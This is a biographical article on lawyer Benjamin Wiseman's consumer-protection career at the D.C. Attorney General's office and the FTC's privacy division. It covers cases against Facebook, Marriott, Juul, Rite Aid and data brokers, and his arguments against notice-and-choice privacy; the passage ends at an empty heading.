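# Benjamin Wiseman: career from the D.C. Attorney General's office to the FTC's privacy division

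## Legal training and the D.C. Attorney General's office, 2016 to 2022

Benjamin Wiseman is an American consumer-protection lawyer. He worked for the attorney general of the District of Columbia from 2016 to 2022, most of that time as director of the Office of Consumer Protection. He then moved to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law, and later headed its privacy division.

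The FTC and the state attorneys general both enforce consumer protection law in the United States. The FTC works nationally under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and each attorney general enforces a similar local statute. The District of Columbia is not a state, but it has its own attorney general and its own statute, the Consumer Protection Procedures Act. A company that misleads customers across the country can therefore face action from the FTC, a single attorney general, or several acting together.

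Under federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and no benefit to them or to competition outweighs that injury.

An FTC case begins with staff lawyers in a division of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, who investigate and send a recommendation to the bureau's leadership. The leadership passes it to the commissioners, who vote on whether to sue or settle. A division head can shape a case but can't bring one without that vote. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated terms, usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

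### Training and first years at the office

Wiseman attended Woodrow Wilson Senior High School in Washington, D.C., earned a bachelor's degree at Brown University and studied law at Georgetown. He then clerked at the federal district court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. After that he was an associate at Covington & Burling, a large Washington law firm. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia gave this history when it announced his later promotion. The D.C. Bar's short biography, *Benjamin M. Wiseman*, lists him in the firm's civil litigation group.

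Wiseman joined the District's Office of Consumer Protection in 2016, when it was about a year old. Karl Racine, who became the District's first elected attorney general in 2015, had made creating a separate consumer office one of his first projects. He hired Philip Ziperman, who had worked in the Maryland attorney general's consumer division since 1997, to run it, according to the office's announcement, *Experienced Consumer-Protection Advocate Phil Ziperman*. In June 2020, Wiseman said on *Price gouging and usury and fraud, oh my!*, a podcast from the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, that the office had only a few attorneys at the start and that he believed he was the first assistant attorney general it hired from outside.

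As an assistant attorney general, he was the office's lead privacy attorney. He checked whether businesses complied with state and federal privacy law, investigated those that failed to protect personal information, and taught the public about privacy. He also handled matters involving for-profit schools, companies that charged student borrowers for sham debt relief, housing providers, and "sharing economy" businesses, which connect customers with drivers or hosts through an app. Both biographies list these areas of work without naming individual cases, so the extent of his role in any particular investigation is unknown.

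The office's announcement of his promotion to director is undated, but he already held the post on 3 October 2018, when he testified before a committee of the D.C. Council, the District's legislature. The promotion therefore came within three years of his arrival.

*Statement of Benjamin M. Wiseman* (Wiseman, 2018) dealt with one of the four bills on the committee's agenda that day, Bill 22-432, the Financial Services Consumer Protection Act of 2017. Part of the bill concerned retail installment contracts, under which a shopper takes goods home and pays for them in stages. Wiseman supported its tougher disclosure rules, but his requests went beyond disclosure. He wanted to work with the committee to clarify what interest and fees sellers could charge, and to strengthen the office's power to sue sellers and finance companies that broke the law. He also backed a requirement that debt collectors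 and third-party loan services hold a license, which he called "an important first step" against illegal collection practices. He was speaking for Racine, so these were the office's positions and may not have been his own ideas.

### Facebook

Many lawyers expected the first Trump administration to bring fewer consumer cases, and in October 2017 Racine told an advertising-law audience that "the states are not going to back down", as LexBlog reported in *Here Come the States* (2017). The office sued Facebook on 19 December 2018, eleven weeks after Wiseman's testimony.

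The suit grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. A personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected the names, birthdates, cities and "likes" of Facebook users who installed it, then collected the same data from all their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, which used it in the 2016 presidential campaign. According to *Prepared Remarks* (Racine, 2018), 862 District residents had downloaded the quiz, and more than 340,000 had their data sold.

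The legal claim rested on what Facebook had told its users. According to Racine, the company had said that an outside app could access only the data of the person who installed it, and that it required developers to respect users' privacy, but it had enforced neither promise. He also accused Facebook of learning about the sale in 2015 and telling nobody for more than two years, of placing the privacy controls for apps separately from its general settings, and of giving favored companies access to data regardless of users' choices. The office asked for restitution, penalties and new safeguards. Racine announced the case himself and did not name the lawyers who had prepared it. Wiseman was very likely involved, since he had specialized in privacy and was now the director, but that is an inference.

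The case continued for years after he left the office. In June 2023 Judge Maurice Ross of the D.C. Superior Court threw it out before trial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Facebook Beats D.C. Suit Over Cambridge Analytica's Data Mining* (2023). He held that Facebook had disclosed its policies so clearly and so often that, as a matter of law, they could not have misled consumers. The main dispute was whether a company that publishes its data practices has been honest about them, even if few people understand what they have accepted.

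On 31 July 2025 the D.C. Court of Appeals revived the suit over the standard of proof. Ross had required "clear and convincing" evidence, but the appeal judges ruled that the District needed only a preponderance of the evidence to prove unintentional misrepresentation, meaning that its account is more likely true than not (Bloomberg Law, *DC Gets Facebook User Data Deception Lawsuit Revived on Appeal*, 2025). They sent the case back to Ross (MediaPost, *Court Restores D.C. Charges Against Meta*).

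In 2022, after reviewing hundreds of thousands of pages from the first case, the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia filed a second suit, this time against Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally. A judge refused to dismiss that case in 2026, according to MLex's *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026).

Neither suit went to trial. In August 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with nearly all the states over harm to children. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, found that the agreement contained a second settlement, in which the attorneys general gave up all claims over Cambridge Analytica in exchange for about $459 million for 46 states and two territories. By his reading, the release covers both of the District's cases. Jason Kint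 runs a trade association of publishers and is a sharp critic of Meta, but his account is consistent with an Associated Press report, *Nearly a decade after the Cambridge Analytica scandal* (Schuettler, 2026), which describes New Mexico as the only state still pursuing the matter. A federal judge approved the agreement on 26 August, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026).

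The District put its share of the settlement at between $90.4 million and $129.4 million in an announcement that the neighborhood blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *In Largest Big Tech Settlement Ever*. That money settles the child-safety suit, not the privacy case.

### Marriott and Juul

Racine (2019) announced the District's case against the hotel company Marriott in *Prepared Remarks* on 9 July 2019. Cohen (2020), writing for a website that follows class actions, listed Wiseman, Jimmy Rock and Matt James as the lawyers representing the District.

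The office accused Marriott of "drip pricing", or advertising a room at one rate and adding a compulsory "resort fee" later in the booking. The *Complaint for Violations of the Consumer Protection Procedures Act* gives an example from June 2019, when Marriott's website offered a room in Las Vegas for $219 a night. The first page of results did not mention any fee. The next page had a small, pale box about a $30 "destination amenity fee", above a "total" that still read $219. The page after that combined the $30 with $33.32 in tax and other government charges in a single $63.32 line for "Taxes and Fees". Customers had to click on a summary of charges to find the fee again. At least 189 Marriott properties added such fees, at $9 to $95 a day.

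Based on these facts, the office alleged that Marriott had misrepresented material facts in a way that tended to mislead, and that it had advertised rooms without intending to sell them at the advertised price. The office sought restitution, civil penalties and an order requiring the first price a customer sees to include the fee. Marriott said in a statement to a radio program that its website showed the fee in the total before a guest completed the reservation. The two sides largely agreed that the fee appeared somewhere, but disagreed about whether late disclosure cures an early misleading price.

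The FTC had warned 22 hotel companies, including Marriott, about resort fees in November 2012, and its economists concluded in 2017 that the practice was likely to harm consumers. The office cited both in its press release, *AG Racine Sues Marriott for Charging Deceptive Resort Fees*. All 50 state attorneys general and the District then investigated the industry together before the District filed its own suit.

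Marriott failed to get the case dismissed (Law360, *Marriott Can't Escape DC's 'Deceptive' Resort Fee Suit*), and it was still open in September 2023, after Wiseman had left. By then Marriott had asked for sanctions against the attorney general's office, alleging that the office had failed to produce evidence of bad faith. The judge declined for the time being, saying he wanted more facts from the District (Hanson, 2023, *Marriott's Sanctions Bid In DC Resort Fees Suit Nixed For Now*). How the case ended is unclear.

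The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia filed the third suit, against the e-cigarette maker Juul and its original parent company, on 26 November 2019, according to the Associated Press article *D.C. government sues Juul over teen use of product* (2019). The suit again concerned deception, alleging that Juul had understated the strength of its nicotine, had sold packs with no nicotine warning until at least 2017, and had called its products safe while knowing of their harmful effects. It also concerned unfairness, accusing Juul of designing and advertising an addictive product to attract teenagers, and of running an online age check so weak that minors could get past it. On the same day, the office sent subpoenas to eight other e-cigarette companies.

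The Juul suit had the clearest result of the three. Under Racine's successor, Brian Schwalb, Juul agreed to pay the District $15.2 million in a consent order that the District entered alongside six states. Juul may no longer use anyone under 35 in its advertising or advertise through social media channels that young people use, and it must check the identity of online buyers and get an adult's signature. At least half the money must go toward repairing the damage to public health. In *AG Schwalb Secures $15.2 Million from JUUL for Preying on District Children*, Schwalb's office called it the largest litigated settlement it had won under the District's consumer statute and credited three lawyers with handling the matter, not including Wiseman, who was by then at the FTC.

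### Choosing large targets, and the pandemic

In January 2020, with all three cases pending, the host of The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a Washington radio program, asked Wiseman what he considered before suing such a large company. Wiseman answered that the same rules applied to large and small companies: be honest, and do not leave out things that matter to a purchase. He said the first factor in deciding to sue was the number of residents affected. By his account, Facebook's failures had affected half the District's population, and tens of thousands of residents had stayed at Marriott hotels. He also considered whether the harm fell on vulnerable people, and gave Juul and schoolchildren as an example. When the host suggested that newer business models like Facebook's and DoorDash's might lack legal precedent, he said the office approached them as it would any other case.

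Heidi Li Feldman, a Georgetown law professor on the same program, added an argument he had not made. A hidden hotel fee is too small for any one guest to hire a lawyer over, she said, but it adds up to millions of dollars across all guests. If a public office does not sue, quite possibly nobody will. She also responded to a statement Juul had sent the program, which listed the products and advertising it had withdrawn. She said those steps concerned future conduct, while a lawsuit can make a company pay for harm it has already done.

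On air, Wiseman mistakenly said the office had alleged that Marriott collected hundreds of millions of dollars from District residents. In the complaint, that figure is Marriott's revenue from resort fees everywhere. For District consumers, the office alleged "well in excess of a million dollars". This much smaller amount does not change the legal argument.

Two months later the pandemic reached Washington, and the office began receiving many more ordinary complaints. Wiseman said on the National Consumers League podcast that the office received 1,200 to 1,500 complaints in a normal year, but had received 900 in the four months since the crisis began, about 600 of them related to COVID. He described this as nearly a tripling, but by his own figures it was closer to a doubling.

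About 170 of the complaints concerned price gouging, or steep markups on essentials during an emergency, typically bleach and disinfectant wipes. After investigators confirmed some of them, the office sent 25 cease-and-desist letters to District businesses. A group of attorneys general also wrote jointly to Amazon and Walmart about markups on their websites. Gyms that had closed but kept charging their members drew the most complaints. The District and several states got one chain, Washington Sports Club, to freeze memberships for free and refund people who had complained. Wiseman said most businesses had been willing to find a compromise.

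In June 2020 the office also sued Elevate, an online lender, over loans with annual interest rates of 99 to 251 percent. The legal limit in D.C. is 6 or 24 percent, depending on the loan. By the time of the lawsuit, he said, the office had 15 attorneys, paralegals and investigators, and had recovered nearly $15 million for consumers since 2015. About $1 million of that came from mediation, in which staff without law degrees settle individual disputes by talking to both sides.

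### Departure

Wiseman left for the FTC in 2022. His successor, Adam Teitelbaum, had joined the D.C. office in June 2021 as a senior trial lawyer and became deputy director of the consumer office in March 2022. In a February 2023 profile for the National Association of Attorneys General, Teitelbaum wrote that he became director when Wiseman went to the FTC "soon after". That puts the departure in the spring or summer of 2022, and no later than 3 November, when Teitelbaum (2022), in *Statement of Adam Teitelbaum*, addressed the D.C. Council as director. By the time he wrote the profile, the team had grown to 20 people. He described much the same approach to choosing cases, which was to work where the impact is greatest, protect the most vulnerable residents, and balance purely local matters with those that may have a national effect.

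## The Federal Trade Commission and its privacy cases, 2022 to January 2025

Wiseman joined the FTC as deputy director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, where he oversaw work on advertising and financial practices. He knew both subjects from the District, where his office had sued over hotel prices, e-cigarette advertising and high-interest loans. He then became associate director of the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, which handles privacy, data security and credit reporting.

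He supervised more than 45 lawyers in the division, according to *Benjamin Wiseman*, a biography from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A biography from PLI, a legal-training provider, puts the number at more than 40. Besides enforcing existing privacy and security laws, the division worked on newer subjects such as artificial intelligence, advertising technology, health data, children's privacy and biometrics (identifying people by their faces, fingerprints and other bodily features).

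Neither biography gives the month he took over. He held the post by February 2024, and *Data Privacy and Consumer Protection with the FTC's Ben Wiseman* (Sherman, Wiseman and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, gave him that title on 2 April. The FTC announced five of its main privacy settlements between June 2023 and January 2024, when he may or may not have been in charge of the division, so it is hard to tell how much credit he should get for them. The agency's announcements of the 1Health.io, TransUnion, Rite Aid and InMarket settlements name the staff lawyers who led each case, and he is not among them. He discussed several of the cases publicly in 2024, but as the FTC's work rather than his own.

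### 1Health.io and TransUnion

In June 2023 the FTC accused 1Health.io, a California company formerly named Vitagene, of mishandling its customers' genetic data. The company sold DNA test kits and sent customers reports on their ancestry and their risk of health problems. It promised "rock-solid security", but the FTC alleged that it kept nearly 2,400 health reports and the raw genetic data of at least 227 people unencrypted in online storage that was open to the public. The company received at least three warnings over two years, and investigated only after a security researcher contacted it in June 2019. It had also promised to destroy saliva samples soon after analysis, but had no policy to make sure that its laboratory did so.

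The more unusual charge concerned 1Health.io's privacy policy. In 2020 the company changed the policy so that it could share personal data with more kinds of businesses, such as supermarket chains and supplement makers. The new terms also applied to people who had already sent in their DNA, and the company neither notified them nor asked for their consent.

The FTC treated the broken promises as deception and the rewritten policy as an unfair practice, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Enters Consent Decree with Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Company*. Unfairness fits the policy change better than deception does, because a company that publishes its new terms accurately may not have misled anyone, but customers who have already handed over a DNA sample cannot avoid those terms.

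The order became final in September 2023. It requires 1Health.io to get express consent before sharing health data, to tell its laboratories to destroy samples more than 180 days old, and to run a proper security program. The company also paid $75,000. A year later the FTC (2024) sent refunds to more than 2,400 customers, an average of at most about $31 each.

The TransUnion case, announced in October 2023, was based on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile reports on people to follow reasonable procedures to keep those reports accurate. A TransUnion subsidiary provided landlords with background reports on prospective tenants, including eviction records obtained from another company, LexisNexis. The FTC sued together with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer finance.

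The two agencies alleged several kinds of error. One eviction case could appear as several. Some reports showed an eviction filing but left out that a court had dismissed the case, and others said the landlord had won a case that had been dismissed. Money that a landlord had only claimed appeared under the label "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it. Some reports included sealed court records. TransUnion also often failed to tell tenants which outside company had supplied a record, which made mistakes harder to correct.

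TransUnion agreed to pay $11 million in compensation and a $4 million penalty, the largest sum the FTC had ever recovered in a tenant-screening case. It also had to exclude sealed and unresolved cases from its reports and disclose its sources to consumers who asked. PYMNTS's *TransUnion Faces Allegations of Violations of Fair Credit Reporting Act* quotes the company as saying the settlement reflected "the agencies' evolving regulatory objectives". Wiseman cannot have started this case, because he joined the FTC in 2022 and TransUnion had already taken steps in 2021 to stop the duplicate entries after learning of the agency's investigation.

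### Rite Aid and facial recognition

On 19 December 2023 the FTC sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in federal court in Pennsylvania and filed a proposed settlement the same day. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It did not tell customers, and it instructed employees not to.

The FTC's complaint (2023) described how Rite Aid built the watchlist that its system used to produce matches. Employees took pictures of suspects from security footage or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license. They added a name, year of birth and description of the alleged behavior if they had them. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

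Cameras then captured the faces of people entering or walking through the store, and software from an outside vendor compared them with the watchlist. Each comparison produced a confidence score, a number estimating how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold chosen by Rite Aid and its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

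Many of the alerts were wrong. In one five-day period, a single watchlist picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores around the country. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Those alerts made up nearly 5 percent of the system's total for the period, which implies a total of a little over 20,000 in about two months. Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

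A false match could lead staff to follow shoppers, search them, accuse them of theft in front of their children or coworkers, or make them leave without their medicine. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother said she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another store, employees called the police and told a Black woman to leave, though they described the person in the watchlist picture as "a white lady with blonde hair".

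The FTC alleged that the system was especially likely to harm Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers, partly because of where Rite Aid had installed it. About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The evidence on accuracy is less direct. Low-confidence alerts, which were more often wrong, were more common in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian, and for watchlist entries with typically female names. The complaint gives no error rates by race or sex, which Rite Aid had never tried to measure.

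Rite Aid had tested very little else. It did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had checked the software's accuracy, and it signed a contract in which the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot in a few stores but did not count the false matches. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again neither asked for nor received any test results.

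The in-store checks were also weak. Employees were meant to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most watchlist entries had no first or last name. The company's rules called for evenly lit, front-facing photographs, but staff regularly uploaded blurry or dark ones. Training was supposed to last an hour or two and mostly covered how to use the app and add people to the list. When employees received an alert with instructions only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, they more often recorded asking the shopper to leave than observing them.

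The complaint had two counts, both for unfair practices. The first was that Rite Aid acted on facial recognition alerts without taking reasonable steps against foreseeable mistakes. The count did not treat the technology as illegal in itself. Shoppers could hardly avoid the harm because they did not know the system existed. The second count concerned a 2010 FTC order that required Rite Aid to protect personal information. Since 2017 the company had shared this information with more than 420 outside service providers, and in many cases it had no proper record of checking their security.

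#### The ban and the deletion order

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also restricts other automated systems that use biometric information for those purposes. Rite Aid must have solid evidence that such a system is accurate before using it, and must shut the system down if errors create a risk of harm that the company cannot control. The company must also post clear notices in stores, write to anyone it adds to a watchlist or takes action against, and answer complaints in writing.

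Rite Aid also had to delete the photos and videos from the old system and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, according to the FTC's business blog. This remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement, after ordinary disgorgement, in which a company gives up the money it made by breaking the law. Deleting the photos alone may achieve little, because software already trained on them can keep working without them. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own images and 60 days to find every outside company that had received them and tell it to do the same, according to HIPAA Journal. Rite Aid also had to tell those companies to delete any algorithms or products they had developed from the images.

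The remedy applies only to what came from Rite Aid's images, so a vendor that had trained its software on other pictures could keep that software and sell it to another store. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, so it lost no working system. In practice, the remedy mainly prevented Rite Aid from restarting with the old watchlist after the ban.

Rite Aid paid no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). One reason may be that the company had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier. Another is that the Supreme Court had made it much harder in 2021 for the FTC to recover money for consumers unless a company had broken a specific rule. Wiseman mentioned this problem in a 2024 interview with The Record, *A top FTC official on the consumer privacy message*.

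In its reply, quoted in Chain Store Age's *Rite Aid won't use facial recognition*, Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology in a "small group of stores" more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating its use. The FTC said the company had stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent, and both accounts could be true. According to the complaint, the roughly 130 stores in the five-day episode were a majority of those using the system, so the total at that time was probably below 300. The case settled at once, so no court tested the allegations.

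Three commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case. The FTC was demanding documents from Rite Aid in December 2022, so the investigation was under way at least a year before the settlement. Wiseman may have supervised its last stage, but no source shows he was in charge when it began.

### Location and browsing data

The next two settlements involved companies that made money from people's location data. The FTC (2024) announced the first on 9 January 2024, with X-Mode Social, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal information), and its successor, Outlogic. X-Mode sold raw phone location data precise enough to show visits to medical and reproductive health clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. It did not remove such places from the data until May 2023, and it lacked adequate safeguards on how buyers used the data.

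The FTC charged X-Mode with both unfair and deceptive practices. The settlement was the agency's first with a data broker over sensitive location data, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Data Broker X-Mode*. The order bans the company from selling or sharing data about sensitive locations and requires it to keep a list of them. X-Mode must also check that the apps and other suppliers of its data have obtained people's informed consent.

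Later in January the FTC settled with InMarket Media, which used location data to target advertising. InMarket ran a shopping-rewards app and a shopping-list app, and supplied code that other developers built into their apps. When InMarket asked users of its apps for their location, it told them this was for rewards or reminders. It did not mention that it would combine the location data with other data to sort people into nearly 2,000 advertising groups, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". InMarket kept location data for five years, which the FTC said was longer than it needed.

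InMarket had therefore told people about some uses of their data but not the most important one. The FTC treated the resulting lack of informed consent as unfair. Its order went further than the one against X-Mode by banning InMarket from selling or licensing any precise location data, including data about places that weren't sensitive. The FTC had never imposed such a ban before.

Both companies also had to delete their old location data and any products made from it. This could cost them far more than the same remedy cost Rite Aid, because their business was data and data products. But they could keep the data if they obtained consent, removed identifying details, or made it non-sensitive.

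Wiseman may not yet have headed the division when the FTC announced these two settlements, but he was its head by the time they became final, X-Mode's in April 2024 and InMarket's on 1 May. The FTC approved the final X-Mode order 3-0. Two new commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, did not participate.

Wiseman held the post by February 2024, when the FTC announced its settlement with the antivirus company Avast. The agency accused Avast of selling records of its users' web browsing after promising that its products would block online tracking. The charges covered deception and unfairness. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising.

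### Kochava

The other companies settled without contesting the FTC's case before a judge, but Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, fought for more than three years. The FTC sued it in August 2022, shortly after Wiseman joined the agency, and alleged that it sold location data from hundreds of millions of phones without their owners' knowledge or consent. The data could reveal visits to clinics, places of worship and shelters. The FTC's legal claim was that the sales were unfair because people who did not know about them could not protect themselves from the consequences.

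On 3 February 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. Three former federal officials describe the ruling in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*. The judge held that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under the FTC Act. Kochava objected that none of the FTC's examples of harm involved Kochava's data. The judge answered that the FTC only had to show that harm was likely, and that harm from the sale of similar data supported its claim. At that stage a judge takes the allegations as true, so the ruling supported the FTC's legal theory without deciding what Kochava had done.

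The FTC filed a second amended complaint against Kochava in July 2024, while Wiseman headed the privacy division. The case was still open when the agency's leadership changed in January 2025. In February 2026 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026). The commissioners approved it 2–0, and the FTC filed the proposed order on 4 May, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026).

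In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Kochava and its subsidiary admit no wrongdoing. They may not sell or share sensitive location data, except to provide a service that a consumer has directly requested and expressly agreed to. Within 90 days after the order takes effect, they must also make the location data they collected without express consent either non-sensitive or impossible to link to a person, unless they have records showing that people agreed to its collection and use.

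The former officials welcomed the settlement but considered it weaker than the X-Mode order. That order bars X-Mode from using sensitive location data in its own products, with some exceptions, while Kochava's bars it only from selling or disclosing such data. Kochava must publish a schedule for deleting data, but its order does not explicitly ban keeping data indefinitely, as X-Mode's does. Compared with X-Mode's, Kochava's list of sensitive places omits prisons, union offices and services for immigrants, and adds military and federal law enforcement sites. The Kochava order does include schools and childcare centers, although the officials say it drops them.

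The settlement needed a judge's signature to take effect, though they describe it as final. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still called it a proposed settlement on 3 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the judge has signed it since.

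## Talks and interviews, and what he said in them

Wiseman made at least seven public appearances as head of the privacy division between February 2024 and April 2025, several of them to audiences of the companies his division investigated and the lawyers who advise them. In the first, a speech at Harvard Law School, he said that employers were using surveillance technology and AI to infringe workers' privacy, and that the personal data they gathered was not always properly safeguarded, IAPP reported.

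On 2 April, Wiseman spoke with Sherman and colleagues on a podcast for Lawfare, whose audience follows law and national security. They discussed health, location and children's privacy, and what the FTC can do to a company besides fining it. Later that month he recorded a podcast interview for MLex, a regulatory news service read mostly by companies and law firms. The episode, *Privacy Matters* (2024), came out on 2 May and covered subjects including addictive algorithms and unfair uses of AI.

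He explained his reasoning most fully in an interview with Suzanne Smalley of The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The interview is undated, but it appeared on or shortly before 2 June 2024, since it discusses an FTC blog post of 14 May and the news aggregator Techmeme linked to it on 2 June under the heading *Q&A with FTC's Privacy and Identity Protection executive Ben Wiseman* (Smalley, 2024).

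That year he also spoke over lunch at a New York summit of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body that writes privacy principles for online advertisers. The group published its account, *Summit Snapshot* (2024), on 18 September, but the summit may have taken place months earlier, because its program describes federal privacy law as a current issue "this spring". The Privacy + Security Academy scheduled him for a keynote conversation with Paul Schwartz, a Berkeley law professor, on 25 October 2024 at its Washington conference, which advertised more than 900 participants.

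It is hard to say how much of what Wiseman said was his own opinion. The advertising group noted that he was giving his own views and not the Commission's. But in The Record interview he mostly explained the commissioners' decisions, referred to the agency as "we", and introduced his main argument as one that many of the commissioners had been making. His superior, Samuel Levine, then director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, also made it in very similar words. MediaPost quoted Levine telling a data-broker trade group that privacy regulation rested on "the fiction of notice and choice". There is no sign that Wiseman originated the argument he defended.

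### From notice and consent to limits on conduct

Under the approach known as notice and choice, a company may use people's data if it discloses the use and they accept. Wiseman told The Record that both parts fail. He said people are not really notified if they would have to read "hundreds of thousands of pages" of privacy policies, and that their consent means little if they lack the information to choose or have no real alternative because so much of life, including work, now happens online.

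Solving the first problem would not solve the second. Even a one-page policy that everyone understood would not help an employee who has to use the software the employer picked.

He then said that for decades companies' business model had rewarded them for collecting as much information as possible. He blamed this for scams, for the exposure of people's visits to clinics and places of worship, and for a greater risk of data breaches. Because disclosure and consent had not restrained companies, the FTC had begun using its orders to restrict the conduct itself, through terms he called "substantive protections".

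Some of these terms ban a particular practice. Others require data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. Wiseman justified this requirement by saying that a breach can do less harm when a company holds less data. He presented algorithmic disgorgement, the deletion remedy in the Rite Aid case, as a way to change companies' incentives.

In mid-2024, Wiseman said that about eight cases had required companies to delete data products and about 17 had included specific data-minimization terms. He did not list the cases. *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025), an FTC summary covering June 2021 to January 2025, names five cases that required companies to delete models or algorithms and ten that required them to minimize data or set a schedule for deleting it.

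The first gap may be a matter of definition. The summary's five cases exclude Rite Aid, X-Mode and InMarket, although all three had to delete products derived from their data. Adding them makes eight. The second gap is harder to explain because, although the summary does list 17 cases in which companies had to delete data, one of them, against the messaging app NGL, dates from July 2024, after the interview.

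### Holyoak's objection

Melissa Holyoak, a Republican who joined the Commission in 2024, answered this line of argument in a speech to the advertising industry on 17 September that year, *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (Holyoak, 2024). She was giving her own views and did not mention Wiseman. She accepted much of his starting point, saying that the FTC had relied too heavily on the fiction of informed consent and that she did not think she had ever read a privacy policy in full. But she denied that the agency had moved beyond notice and choice. She argued that the "bans" in its recent orders were specific prohibitions with exceptions and consent requirements, and were not very different from what it had done before.

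The orders partly support her view. Wiseman told The Record that in the cases against X-Mode and InMarket "we banned the practice entirely". His description fits the InMarket order better than the X-Mode order, which covers only sensitive places, and both orders made some allowance for consent. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, Christopher Mufarrige, who became director of the bureau in 2025, later made a similar complaint about attempts to "recast" notice-and-choice settlements as something more.

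Holyoak preferred to repair notice and choice. She suggested more competition between companies over privacy, better default settings so that people need fewer notices, and clearer notices backed by some fixed protections. Her main reason was that people want different things. She cited research in which most consumers chose being tracked over paying for online content, but acknowledged in a footnote that the researchers had not offered free content with ads that don't depend on tracking. The finding therefore shows that many people would rather not pay, but it is weaker evidence that they don't mind being tracked.

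Her objection to data minimization is harder to answer. She imagined a free fashion blog that may collect only the data it needs to provide its service. A blog needs no personal data, but the owner could redefine the service as a blog that is free because it shows targeted advertising, which requires a lot of data. The owner could then redefine it again as a blog funded by both advertising and selling data to brokers. Each version satisfies the rule, and readers would find the difference only in a long privacy policy, which was the original problem.

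Wiseman did not address this problem in the interview. It matters more for a general rule than for an order against one company, because an order can name the data and the uses it forbids. Holyoak agreed with him that nobody can steal or misuse data that a company never collected. She also voted for the amended complaint against Kochava, because she thought the misuse of location data that reveals medical, political or religious activity was a grave danger. They disagreed mostly about how far to go beyond such data.

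### Refunds and the case for new rules

The FTC, under Chair Lina Khan, had started its commercial surveillance rulemaking in August 2022 to write market-wide rules on how companies collect and use personal data. Wiseman would not discuss what the rule might contain, but he gave The Record two general reasons why the agency was writing more rules.

The first concerned returning money to consumers. For years the FTC had relied on a provision that lets it seek injunctions in federal court, and had also used it to ask judges to make companies repay their customers. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision does not authorize such repayments. Wiseman said the decision took away the Commission's most effective tool for returning money to consumers. The agency can still seek refunds when a company has broken a specific rule, so each new rule restores some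 of that power for the conduct it covers.

His second reason was that suing companies one at a time might not be enough to deal with problems across a whole market. An order against one data broker does not bind its competitors, who can carry on until the FTC investigates them too.

Holyoak's speech contains a reply to both. She said Congress could restore the FTC's refund power, but might refuse if it could not trust the agency to stay within the law as written. She also pointed out that the FTC can propose a rule of this type only if it has reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practices are "prevalent". This means the unlawful version of a practice has to be common, not just the practice itself. If the problems were as widespread as Wiseman suggested, the FTC should have been able to meet that test, but a handful of successful cases would not be enough.

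The FTC had received about 11,000 comments on the rulemaking, and Wiseman said his staff were reviewing them closely. When Smalley asked what a second Trump administration might mean for the effort, he replied, "We're just going about our work."

He spoke more favorably about legislation. Asked about the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill that would have given the FTC new powers, he said the Commission had long supported a comprehensive privacy law. He thought baseline protections would be very positive, partly because new AI businesses were continuing the practice of collecting too much data.

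### Artificial intelligence and changed terms

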